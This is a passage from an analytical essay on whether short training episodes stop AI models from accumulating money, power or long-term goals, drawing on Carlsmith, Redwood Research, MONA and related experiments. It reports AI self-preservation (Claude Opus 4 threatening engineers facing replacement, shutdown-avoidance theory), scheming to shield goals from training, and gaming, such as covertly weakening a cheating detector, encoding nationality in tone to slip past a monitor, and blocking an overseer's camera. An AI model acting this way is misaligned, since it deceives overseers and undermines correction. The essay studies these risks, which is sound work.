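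However, training applies no direct pressure towards beyond-episode goals, and it penalises them whenever they reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem and instead writes a letter asking the world to solve it within the next century. Suppose that working on the problem gives the model a 40% chance of solving it, while the letter gives a 70% chance that somebody will solve it eventually, and that nobody else will solve it without the letter. A model that only wants the problem solved one day writes the letter and scores zero, while a model that wants to solve it now scores 0.4 on average. Training therefore moves the first model towards the second.

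This pressure exists only if the model thinks a letter could reach someone, or if it wastes time considering the idea. Developers can create the temptation deliberately by offering the coin-collecting model a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and training it not to wait. Carlsmith thinks this will often work before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model that wants coins for ever might refuse the later coins so that training doesn't change its goal. Training would then reward the refusal and leave the goal unchanged.

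A model may also measure time differently from its developers. If every training task allows 100 clicks, the model might learn to care about the next 100 clicks without learning how long they take. With a user who replies once a day, 100 clicks could take weeks. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely. Measuring time this way would give a model some reason to keep money for a few weeks, but it doesn't explain a desire to be rich decades from now.

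The way people grade a model's work could have a larger effect. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, a model adds features to a company's software, and a programmer scores each one by guessing how many users it will attract. The episode ends with the score, but the model can do well by learning to predict user growth itself and choosing features that increase it, so it learns to aim at something that happens long after the reset. Grading business plans by their likely profits would similarly teach a model to aim at money years ahead, even though the model never received any. I think this is one of the likelier routes, because developers want models to give good long-term advice.

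Finally, a model might start with various impulses to collect coins, reflect on them, and decide that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have reached very long-term goals by reflecting on ethics in this way. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because many capable people never reflect like this, and others do but still choose short-term goals.

### A longer goal as a reason to behave well

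The second route requires a model that already understands how training works. Suppose it is curious, but only about things it can find out in the current episode, and its curiosity sometimes distracts it from the task and lowers its reward. Training could weaken the curiosity, or extend it so that the model wants to learn about the universe for decades to come. The extended curiosity would give the model a reason to do the task well, because a high score would protect that curiosity from further changes until the model was free to act on it. Training, not the model's own reasoning, produces the longer-term goal, because a model that has the goal will reason about training and score higher.

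But training works through tiny adjustments, each of which has to increase reward. Extending the time horizon of the model's curiosity by a minute gives the model no reason to protect that curiosity from training, so the first adjustment doesn't increase reward. Carlsmith compares this to slightly changing the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to try to make him care about the distant future. He doubts this would work but doesn't rule it out, because people had similar doubts about the evolution of the eye and were wrong.

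It is easier to see how training could strengthen a long-term goal that the model already has. Ngo and colleagues describe a model with broad goals that behaves well in training because it expects to be penalised for behaving badly. The reward it earns then reinforces the goals that led it to behave well. If this happened, training would favour whichever goals gave the model the strongest reason to cooperate. Carlsmith suggests that goals requiring enormous resources would provide such a reason particularly reliably. If so, training would favour a lasting desire for resources, however short the episodes, whereas on the first route it merely fails to remove one.

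### What if training picks a goal at random?

In their shutdown proof, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from a "training-compatible goal set", so the proof doesn't address which goals training is more likely to produce. The set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions were the best in all the states it visited during training. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the agent's behavior in training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

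The proof relies on swapping the rewards of states the agent never visited in training. Those rewards had no effect on what it learned, so swapping any two gives another goal compatible with its training. If shutting down is best under some goal, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of those states lets the agent collect the higher reward repeatedly by continuing to run.

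If there are n states the agent could keep returning to, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. The agent would therefore avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is half of them when n is 1 and 90% when n is 9.

The proof relies on the random choice, the high discount factor γ and the wholly unfamiliar situation. It also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no reward is negative. Krakovna and Kramar ask for research on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

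The random choice looks the least realistic of these. If training had assigned arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar states, the CoinRun agent should have behaved erratically when the coin moved, but its behavior was simple and predictable. Real networks seem to extend familiar patterns to new situations, so what they do there depends on which patterns they learned.

A high γ means the agent's goal gives weight to rewards many steps ahead, but the goal doesn't have to last forever. Suppose it covers only the next 30 steps, without discounting, and the agent can reach a good state at step 10 and stay there. The agent would collect that state's reward 21 times, easily enough for the same comparison to work. For most goals of this kind, the agent would avoid shutdown until the 30 steps were over and have no reason to avoid it after that.

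Avoiding shutdown is also different from gathering resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises Turner and colleagues for moving from one to the other "without extended argument". Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't supply that argument, because an agent can stay switched on without owning anything.

### Wanting reward itself

A model might also come to want reward for its own sake. How much it then cares about the future depends on whether it wants reward only for the current episode or for every copy of itself that shares its weights.

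The 2026 post mentioned earlier, on whether AI systems will seek reward beyond the current episode, gives two reasons to expect the broader version early in training. Human writing usually refers to an AI system by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Developers also train a consistent character into their models, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude aims to give it a stable sense of identity. A model with this background may think of "itself" as the weights, or even as every model called Claude. In one example, researchers built a model to cheat on tasks, then asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector. It quietly weakened them, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had set out to make the model cheat.

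Reinforcement learning may then narrow the model's concern to the current episode. Thinking about other episodes takes effort that brings no reward, and helping them can reduce reward if the episodes interact. The change may also be small, since the model wants reward either way and only its idea of itself has to shift. For systems in the near future, the post's main writer assigns a 55% probability to reward-seekers that care only about the current episode, 25% to models that care about later episodes and behave well in training to protect that goal, and 20% to models that care about later episodes but don't protect the goal.

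These tentative figures divide up the models that seek reward. They don't estimate how many models will seek reward. The 45% isn't the probability that a model will want lasting wealth, because a model could care about all its current copies and still not care about what happens next month.

Redwood Research counts reward-seekers as one kind of "fitness-seeker", an AI that wants whatever led training or developers to select it. One fitness-seeker might want only its current action to be reinforced, another might want reward for the whole episode, and a third might want influence over how the released AI behaves. Redwood distinguishes all of these from schemers, which want influence as a means to some further goal.

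Kokotajlo suggested that training could remove the reasoning behind a useful habit and leave the habit as a desire. Redwood applies much the same idea to schemers, which have to keep working out that a high score now will serve their long-term goals. If that reasoning always reaches the same answer, it does nothing useful in training and may fade, leaving a model that just wants the high score. In Kokotajlo's version, the process creates a lasting desire for resources, but in Redwood's it replaces a long-term goal with a short-term one. So whether the process favours accumulation depends on which habit the reasoning had produced.

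Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* expects many of these motives to be short-sighted, because training rewarded only fairly immediate consequences. Developers could often satisfy them with few resources. But Redwood thinks they may be unstable. After release, a model that wants reward may find that nobody is training it any more and have to work out what it wants instead. A very ambitious task could also give a model a long-term goal. Any copy that acquires such a goal has a reason to preserve and spread it, unlike a copy that cares only about the present. A model that wants influence and has secured it for the near future might then give more weight to a faint concern for the long term. Redwood describes all this as speculative.

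Even a model that remains short-sighted could accumulate lasting resources if someone else wants them. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that a person could offer the stamp collector stamps today in exchange for payment tomorrow. The collector would then have to arrange for tomorrow's money to arrive, although it cares only about today's stamps. Similarly, someone who needs cash this afternoon benefits from owning a bond that matures in ten years, because they can sell it this morning. The model would accumulate these resources only as a means to its short-term goal, and only if it could trade before the reset.

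### Attitudes picked up from human writing

If a language model learns to like money from the text it is trained on before reinforcement learning, the length of its later episodes can't be the cause, although those episodes might still weaken the liking.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI can affect a model in this way. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. The misaligned action, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, was always one that would help with many different aims. For some of the choices, they had written documents showing an AI in a similar situation and added them to the training text of two of the models.

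| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| The usual amount, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual amount, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The text the models were trained on clearly affected their choices, and documents about good behaviour had the largest effect. Some of the effect of this text lasted after all the models had gone through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI then made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, against 34% for the model trained on the usual text. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also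 did better than the usual-text model after the further training, so those documents did no lasting harm.

The experiment is about stories about AI, but the worry here is what models learn from human greed. The model trained on almost no text about AI was still trained on plenty about people, and it made misaligned choices 22% to 31% of the time. Human attitudes might explain some of these choices. But random guessing would be misaligned 50% of the time, so many could simply be a small model's mistakes.

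Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for why Claude Opus 4, in tests before its release, sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself, and that the company says later models never made such threats. Futurism's *Blame Game* quotes Anthropic as saying that the training it did after the model had learned from such text made the behaviour neither worse nor better. If that is right, the model had a self-protective tendency that it had not learned in training episodes.

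*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a more general mechanism, in which a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter description of the theory, *persona selection model*, calls human-like behaviour the default and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. An Assistant modelled on people could have a human liking for money and rank, even if its training episodes lasted only minutes. But human writing also includes many characters, such as some librarians and nurses, who show little interest in getting rich. If the theory is right, whether the Assistant wants money and rank depends heavily on which character the developers choose and how well they refine it.

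Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked at what existing models do when nobody gives them a goal. They placed agents on a grid where every step used energy and an agent that ran out died. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but didn't ask the agents to survive, yet the agents gathered energy. Agents could reproduce once they had 150 units, and most did so at about that level, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. In another run, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once energy was plentiful, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring.

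In the harshest test, two agents started with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, two Gemini models did so in 50%, and the other five models never did. When the instructions called the situation a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%. These percentages are consistent with as few as six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have gone from five attacks to one.

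Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' pretraining. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were presumably trained on much of the same text, and only one of them attacked. The agents also needed energy to stay alive, so they always had a reason to gather it, even if they didn't value it for its own sake.

A grid experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing for an intrinsic desire. A language-model agent had to reach a target in a grid that also contained a key. In one version, the key opened a door blocking the way. In another, there was no door, so the key was useless. In the second version, 75% of the agent's moves off the best route took it towards the key. The agent may have learned from its training text that keys are worth having. But some wrong moves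 would go towards the key by chance, and the agent didn't always pick it up, so the result is better evidence that the key distracted the agent than that the agent wanted it.

The text a model is trained on could also affect how patient it is. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with the kind of questions psychologists use to see whether people prefer a smaller reward now or a larger one later. Models that understood the questions well favoured the later reward when asked to decide for themselves as AI systems. They seem unlikely to have learned this from the length of their training episodes. However, a model gives up nothing by choosing the later reward in a questionnaire, and that choice also matches most financial advice.

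### Being able to go further and wanting to

Several experiments show that models trained on short tasks can succeed at longer ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) studied agents that learn to reach any destination the experimenter names. They say that an agent generalises over the horizon if acting optimally for all nearby destinations means that it also acts optimally for distant ones.

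Under certain conditions, an agent that can make short trips can provably make longer ones too. The best route to a distant place passes through nearer ones. Suppose the agent takes the same action when heading for the distant place as it would when heading for a waypoint on the way there. As long as it can already make every trip of up to 10 metres from every starting point, it can also make every trip of up to 20, and by the same reasoning 40, 80 and so on.

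Real agents make errors, which add up. Myers and colleagues therefore measured how much of an agent's success rate remains each time the distance doubles. In a simple navigation task, the figure was about 0.8 for a method designed to treat distances consistently and about 0.5 for some others. At those rates, an agent that always succeeds on short trips would succeed on about 51% or 13% of trips eight times as long. They also trained simulated four-legged robots to reach destinations up to 10 metres away, then tested them on more distant ones. Some methods carried over much better than others, but none carried over perfectly.

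These agents became able to travel further without coming to want anything more. The experimenter chose every destination, so a robot that walks 40 metres on request hasn't shown that it wants to walk 80. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also measures ability, and found that larger language models can carry out more turns of a task and that giving models more time to think lets them do more in a single turn. The hopping robot that trained in 200-step episodes and then hopped for a million steps is slightly more relevant, because it kept going without new instructions. But hopping was all it had learned to do, and the task had no end point.

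To test whether short episodes can produce a longer-lasting desire, researchers would have to let the agent decide when to stop. They could train it in short episodes where money helps with many different tasks, then give it a long episode in which it already has more money than the task requires and can see that it does. If it kept earning at the expense of the task, its desire for money would have continued after more money stopped being useful, and for longer than a training episode. No published experiment seems to have done this. The work on longer tasks suggests that a model with such a desire, whether from training or from the text it read, could act on it for much longer than any of its training episodes.

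## Does training on longer tasks remove the difference?

A reset discourages only the investments that take longer to pay off than the episode lasts. If developers train models on longer tasks, more investments pay off before the episode ends, so the objection should get weaker. But a task can be long in several ways, and some of them don't change what training rewards.

### Four lengths

Imagine a coding agent that repairs a company's payment system.

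| Length | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | How long a skilled person would need for the job | 8 hours |
| Running time | How long the agent works on it in use | 2 hours |
| Episode length | How long one attempt lasted in training | 30 minutes |
| Reach of credit | How long after an action a reward can still strengthen it | 30 minutes at most |

Only the episode length and the reach of credit directly affect whether accumulation earns reward. The time a task takes a human measures its difficulty. A faster model might do a day of human work in 20 minutes, so its episodes could get shorter while its tasks got harder. An agent can also run for much longer than any training episode. A user can leave it working for a week even if it never trained for more than an hour at a time. Carlsmith suggests that developers may pursue year-long aims by building "language model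 agents" out of trained components, without training the whole system on whether it achieves those aims.

An episode can also be long even if every task in it is short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would not count a thousand maths problems that each take a person an hour as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. But suppose a developer puts all the problems into one episode and rewards the total number solved. A program that the agent writes during the first problem could then help with the other 999, so training would strongly reward building such tools.

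### Training across context windows

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows. When a session nearly fills the window, the model compacts it by discarding much of the history and keeping the most important parts, then continues in a fresh window. It repeats this until it finishes the task. According to OpenAI, the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

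The 24-hour figure measures how long the model ran, so we can learn little from it about incentives. Training across windows could matter more. Clearing a window is a partial reset, because the model loses most of what it has read but keeps its summary and its files. If the final reward covers the whole task, training rewards the model for writing a summary that is useful three windows later. The model would then be learning to accumulate information, carry it past a partial reset and benefit from it afterwards. OpenAI did not disclose how long the training episodes were or whether one reward covered all the windows.

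Episodes can also get longer without anyone intending it. While DeepSeek was training an early version of its R1 reasoning model, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, because longer reasoning earned more reward.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Most published figures for the models of late 2026 are based on how long tasks take humans. The best-known ones come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a human expert would take. The model's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

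METR published the estimates in the first two rows of this table in January 2026. Cotra (2026) gave the estimate in the last row in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, after joining METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

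The intervals widen because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The January suite had 31 tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. By May, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new suite with much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates, and the trend is more certain than any single figure. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier data,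 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a consistent error in those times could more than double or halve a model's horizon.

The figures also depend on the kind of task. Faisal cites a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own work. Naam put the horizon for real tasks, at an 80% success rate, at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 30 to 40 times higher.

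Even an accurate horizon wouldn't show how long a model's training episodes were. METR tests finished models, which are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can also learn skills in short episodes and combine them in a longer task. A model with a one-week horizon could therefore have trained in episodes of a few hours, in which no action would have earned reward for a benefit that came a month later.

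### If an episode lasted a month

If developers trained a model on episodes lasting a full calendar month, Carlsmith takes this to mean that training would directly penalise the model for ignoring what its actions cause a month later. Many more stocks would then be worth building before the reset, including some kinds of reputation that aren't worth building in an hour-long episode. An agent could earn interest, win back a customer it had disappointed, or become the colleague others ask for help.

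A model whose goals end after a month could also behave much more like one whose goals never end. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants only the reward for the current episode. It has little use for a plan to seize control of the process that hands out reward if its episodes last five minutes, but if they last a month, it has reason to join any such plan that would succeed within the month.

Training on longer episodes, like training on shorter ones, would apply no direct pressure to care about anything after the episode ends. Carlsmith points out that a month is still very different from a trillion years, and that no training process on Earth can penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies in the far future.

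Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and will predict them better. If a long-term goal is useful only alongside certain habits and beliefs, the model will already have many of them. He also has an intuition, which he calls very hazy, that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He can't justify this intuition, and he doubts that simplicity explains it, since "five minutes" isn't obviously a simpler idea than "a month".

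The point about habits seems stronger, and it applies directly to money. An agent that has spent thousands of simulated or real months budgeting, borrowing and investing knows how to get rich and has often found money useful. But each time a month ended, any leftover money was worthless. The agent could learn a general liking for money or learn precisely when to stop earning it, depending on whether it could tell when the month would end.

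### The cost of waiting a year

Month-long episodes are expensive, and year-long ones are nearly useless for training. Carlsmith considers a developer who wants a model to maximise a company's profit over the next year. The developer could let the model act, wait a year and reward it according to the profit, but there isn't time to do this often.

Running many copies at once produces more scores but doesn't make them arrive sooner. If a thousand copies each run a company for a year, all their scores arrive at the end of the year, so the developer gets one round of learning, and the improved model needs another year for its next attempt. If the same copies worked on one-hour tasks, they would produce 8.76 million scores in a year, and the model could learn 8,760 times, each time starting from what it had learned the hour before.

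A thousand scores may also be too few to reveal which habits helped. Suppose that half of the copies build up a cash reserve early in the year, and that a reserve raises the chance of making a profit from 50% to 55%. With 500 companies in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily hide a real advantage of 5. With 8.76 million scores, the typical gap due to chance would be about 0.03 points. So even if training can credit early decisions for results at the end of the year, it could still do little to strengthen the habit of saving.

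The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general form of this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A model that learns to predict text gets information from every token, whereas a model that learns by reinforcement may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. A pass or fail result conveys one bit, the maximum, if the model succeeds half the time, but an average of only 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, because the result is nearly certain in advance. Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Longer episodes reduce it further, because the model does more work for each score.

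Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also finds that developers typically need 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when it answers. Ord expected increases of that size to become impractical soon. Time horizons have kept doubling since, so the inefficiency hasn't stopped progress, but it gives developers a reason to let agents run for longer in use and keep their training episodes short.

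However, a shortage of information protects less against a desire for money than it may seem to, because a language model already knows from human writing what saving is and why people do it. Strengthening a tendency the model already has should take far less information than teaching a new one, and a few hundred scores might be enough if saving clearly raised them.

Developers can also avoid the wait. They could reward the company's profit every month and use a learned prediction for the rest of the year, much as the hopping robot's algorithm did at a timeout. The training data would have to include some investments that had matured. Or they could simulate the year. If a simulated year takes ten hours to run, a developer gets 876 rounds of learning in a real year instead of one.

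### Money in a simulated business, tools in a real codebase

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, is a simulation of this kind. A model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and restock the machine. Its score is the money it holds at the end.

If developers trained models on that score, the reset would do little to discourage the pursuit of money. The model would lose its bank balance at the end of the year, but only after the balance had been converted into reward, much as the monkeys exchanged their tokens for juice. Every extra dollar would raise the score, so the model would never have enough. Training would give it no reason to distinguish wanting money for the business from wanting money in general.

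That result comes from the choice of score rather than the length of the year. If the score were the number of customers who found what they wanted, the model would still need money to buy stock, and would still benefit from saving for a second machine in the spring. But any money left in December could have been spent on serving more customers, so training would penalise hoarding.

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test models, and developers use it to compare finished ones. A test score doesn't change a model's weights, but it could still have some influence through the outer loop if a company preferred to release the candidate that made the most money. Developers seldom describe their training environments in detail, so some may already train models in similar businesses. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the MONA method, treat an agent trained to make a profit by using a computer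 as a near-future possibility.

Coding is the better-documented case. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on real software engineering, including writing and reviewing proposed changes to code. The stocks that help in this work are mostly information and working tools. An agent that spends ten minutes learning how a program fits together will make fewer mistakes for the rest of the task, and a good set of automatic tests helps it catch errors each time it changes the code. Money is rarely useful, and there is usually nobody whose respect would help. More computing power or wider access to a company's systems might help, so coding could teach a model to seek these if the training environment lets it get them. In use, OpenAI's default settings let Codex write files only in its own workspace and turn off its network access.

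Longer coding tasks would reward more of the same behavior. A week-long episode gives an agent more reason to write good tools and keep good notes than an hour-long one does, but it doesn't give the agent a career in which to gain money, rank or power. However, some long tasks already involve teams of agents. If each agent's reward depended on whether the others accepted its proposals, a reputation for good proposals could increase its reward within hours.

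Developers have a practical reason to keep favouring tasks like coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A computer can test whether a program works, but it may take years to find out whether a reputation was worth having. The tasks that most resemble a human life are therefore among the hardest to train on.

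### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

Developers who can't wait for long-term results can reward the model for work that looks likely to produce them, as in the earlier example, where software features were graded by how many users they would attract. An episode might last an hour and end with an expert estimating how much the model's decisions will add to the company's profit in three years.

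Carlsmith describes this as deliberately getting a model to learn a goal that differs from its reward. The reward depends on the expert's opinion today, while the developer hopes the model will come to care about the profit itself, but the model may learn to impress the expert instead. Carlsmith compares the model to an employee with a supervisor. If the supervisor is very good at judging which work will lead to long-term profit, and very hard to manipulate, the employee will get the best reviews by pursuing profit without thinking about the supervisor.

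When this works, how far ahead the model looks is limited only by how far ahead the expert looks, not by the length of the episode. This is a more serious problem for the objection than month-long episodes are, because it gets around the reset altogether and costs very little.

Forecasts are also vaguer than results. In Carlsmith's example, a developer can see that a model's plans will probably make the company successful in three years, but can't tell whether they will also do a lot of harm to other people. A reward given after the three years could take that harm into account. The same vagueness could hide a model's liking for money. A plan that builds up a large cash reserve looks prudent to an expert whether the model intends to spend the reserve or keep it, and the company would discover only later that the model never spent it.

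### Long tasks with short credit

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) turns this use of forecasts into a safety method. It credits each step only with that step's own reward and an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues require that the approval not depend on what the action actually causes. A task can then have a thousand steps, with no step receiving credit for later rewards.

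The MONA paper proves that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The agent may still try to make the overseer think well of its present action. But it gains nothing by influencing the overseer now to get easier approval later, so MONA doesn't reward it for seeking rank by building a reputation.

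The loan task shows what a model can learn when it is rewarded at one step for results at a later one. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it. The task was designed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning got round this by describing identical finances in different tones. It called a Welsh teacher's debts very low, but warned that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had an extremely low margin. The tone brought no reward when the model wrote it, but the model used it at the next step to decide whom to accept. The model trained with MONA made its decisions without using nationality, and did about as well as possible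 without it.

In the grid world where longer horizons led agents to block a camera, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera first could push in a second box. An honest agent that pushed in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.9 points, while one that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 30 steps would earn 1.7. Blocking the camera is an investment, since the agent loses a little reward at first and gains more later. When training credited each action only with that step's reward and a good approval signal, the agent pushed in one box and stopped.

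Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. The worse the overseer's foresight, the longer the horizon had to be for the agent to do the task. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon let the agent do the task well without blocking the camera. A developer can therefore adjust the horizon separately from the length of the task. It could be long enough to reward writing a useful script, but too short to reward gathering resources that would become useful hours later. But this was a tiny world, and the agent came from a method that calculates the best action for every position. The experiments with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how well MONA would work on a task that takes a day.

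MONA also has drawbacks. An agent trained with it can learn only plans whose value its overseer can recognize. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably never have found it. Somebody also has to judge each step, and the steps must be small enough to judge accurately. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that simply prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for later systems whose plans people may be unable to follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is probably enough.

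MONA wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to like money. An overseer who thinks a sensible business keeps a reserve will approve of each deposit, so the model will be rewarded at once rather than when the reserve proves useful. If people learn to like money mainly through many small, prompt rewards, prompt approval for saving could teach a model to like it too. MONA would remove the incentive to hoard secretly or in ways overseers can't understand, but the model could still learn its overseers' attitude to saving.

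## Does memory that survives between tasks remove the difference?

A longer task only postpones the reset. Developers have also begun to build agents that keep something when a task ends, such as notes, files or access to a user's email account. Persistent memory is stored information that an agent can still read after a task or session ends. An agent might also keep money or have a lasting effect on the world, such as by winning a customer's trust.

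*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 and separates memory inside the model, such as its weights, from memory outside it. The weights have always survived resets, so the objection concerns every other kind of memory.

Saving is useful to an agent that keeps its money from one task to the next, but the agent becomes more inclined to save only if training also credits saving with the later reward. The table combines these two conditions.

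| What survives between episodes | Training credits earlier acts with later reward | Training does not |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weights | The hopping robot whose algorithm looked past its time limit | Most training on short tasks |
| Notes as well | Agents trained with a cross-episode return | Agents that get notes only after training |
| Notes, money, accounts and other people's trust | People, and agents that keep learning while in use | Assistants in use with fixed weights |

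Most people have savings, a reputation and the ability to keep learning, but an AI system can have any one of these without the others.

### Files that last as long as the task

The simplest kind of memory lasts for one long task. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, gave agents a folder that remained while the system repeatedly cleared their context window. Before each clearing, each agent had to write a file explaining how to continue, and it could also keep any other files.

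The researchers trained a small language model on four kinds of task: shopping for a customer, repairing software, researching a question and improving a machine-learning system. The shopping tasks had six sessions, and the training setup cleared the transcript after each one, so later purchases depended on what the model had written down. The model was rewarded only for the tasks, not for taking notes, and writing notes used up some of its limited actions.

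Training raised the average success rate from 17.4% to 54.4%. The researchers then repeated the training, except that they ignored the turns in which the agent handled its memory files. The agent still had the folder, the tasks and the rewards, but training no longer strengthened good note-taking. The average success rate was only 21.1%, 3.7 percentage points higher than before training.

This is good evidence that persistent memory helps little without credit, because only the credit differs in the comparison. Much of the drop probably came from the compulsory file, since an agent that writes it badly loses track of where it is in the task. Agents trained with only that file still succeeded 41.8% of the time.

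The contents of the files mattered too. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points when the researchers emptied the files at the first clearing, and by 11.5 points when they swapped in notes from an unrelated task.

The agents also made more use of optional notes as training went on. They saved, retrieved and used one in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and in 20.9% in the last quarter. In an alternative design, the same model had six special memory tools instead of ordinary files. It tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed the sequence of saving, retrieving and using a note.

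Luo and colleagues think the model readily learned to use files because it had already seen file commands in its training code, whereas the special tools were new to it. If so, an agent most readily learns to accumulate things that its earlier training made familiar. Human writing makes saving money very familiar, so a model might also learn to save quickly if training rewarded it. The experiment doesn't test this, and a model could know how to save without wanting to be rich.

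The folder lasts for one episode and serves one user, so training gives the agent no reason to leave anything behind when the episode ends. The result also does not show that the agent values notes for their own sake. One could test this by giving it tasks short enough to need no notes and counting how many it writes anyway.

### Credit that crosses a reset

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, deliberately credited actions in one episode with reward from later ones. Their method, LaMer, lets an agent try the same task up to three times. After a failure, the agent writes down what went wrong, and the task restarts from the same position. The agent can read these notes and the record of its earlier attempts.

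For an action in attempt n, the cross-episode return is

Gₙ = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …

where gₙ is the reward from that action to the end of the attempt, and gₙ₊₁ and gₙ₊₂ are the rewards from the next two attempts. Here γ is a discount between attempts, which the researchers set at 0.6. Reward one attempt later therefore counts for 0.6 of its value, and reward two attempts later for 0.36.

Success earned 10 points and failure earned none. If an agent fails twice and then succeeds, its actions get a return of 3.6 in the first attempt, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, ignoring a separate discount within each attempt. Ordinary training would give the two failed attempts a return of zero.

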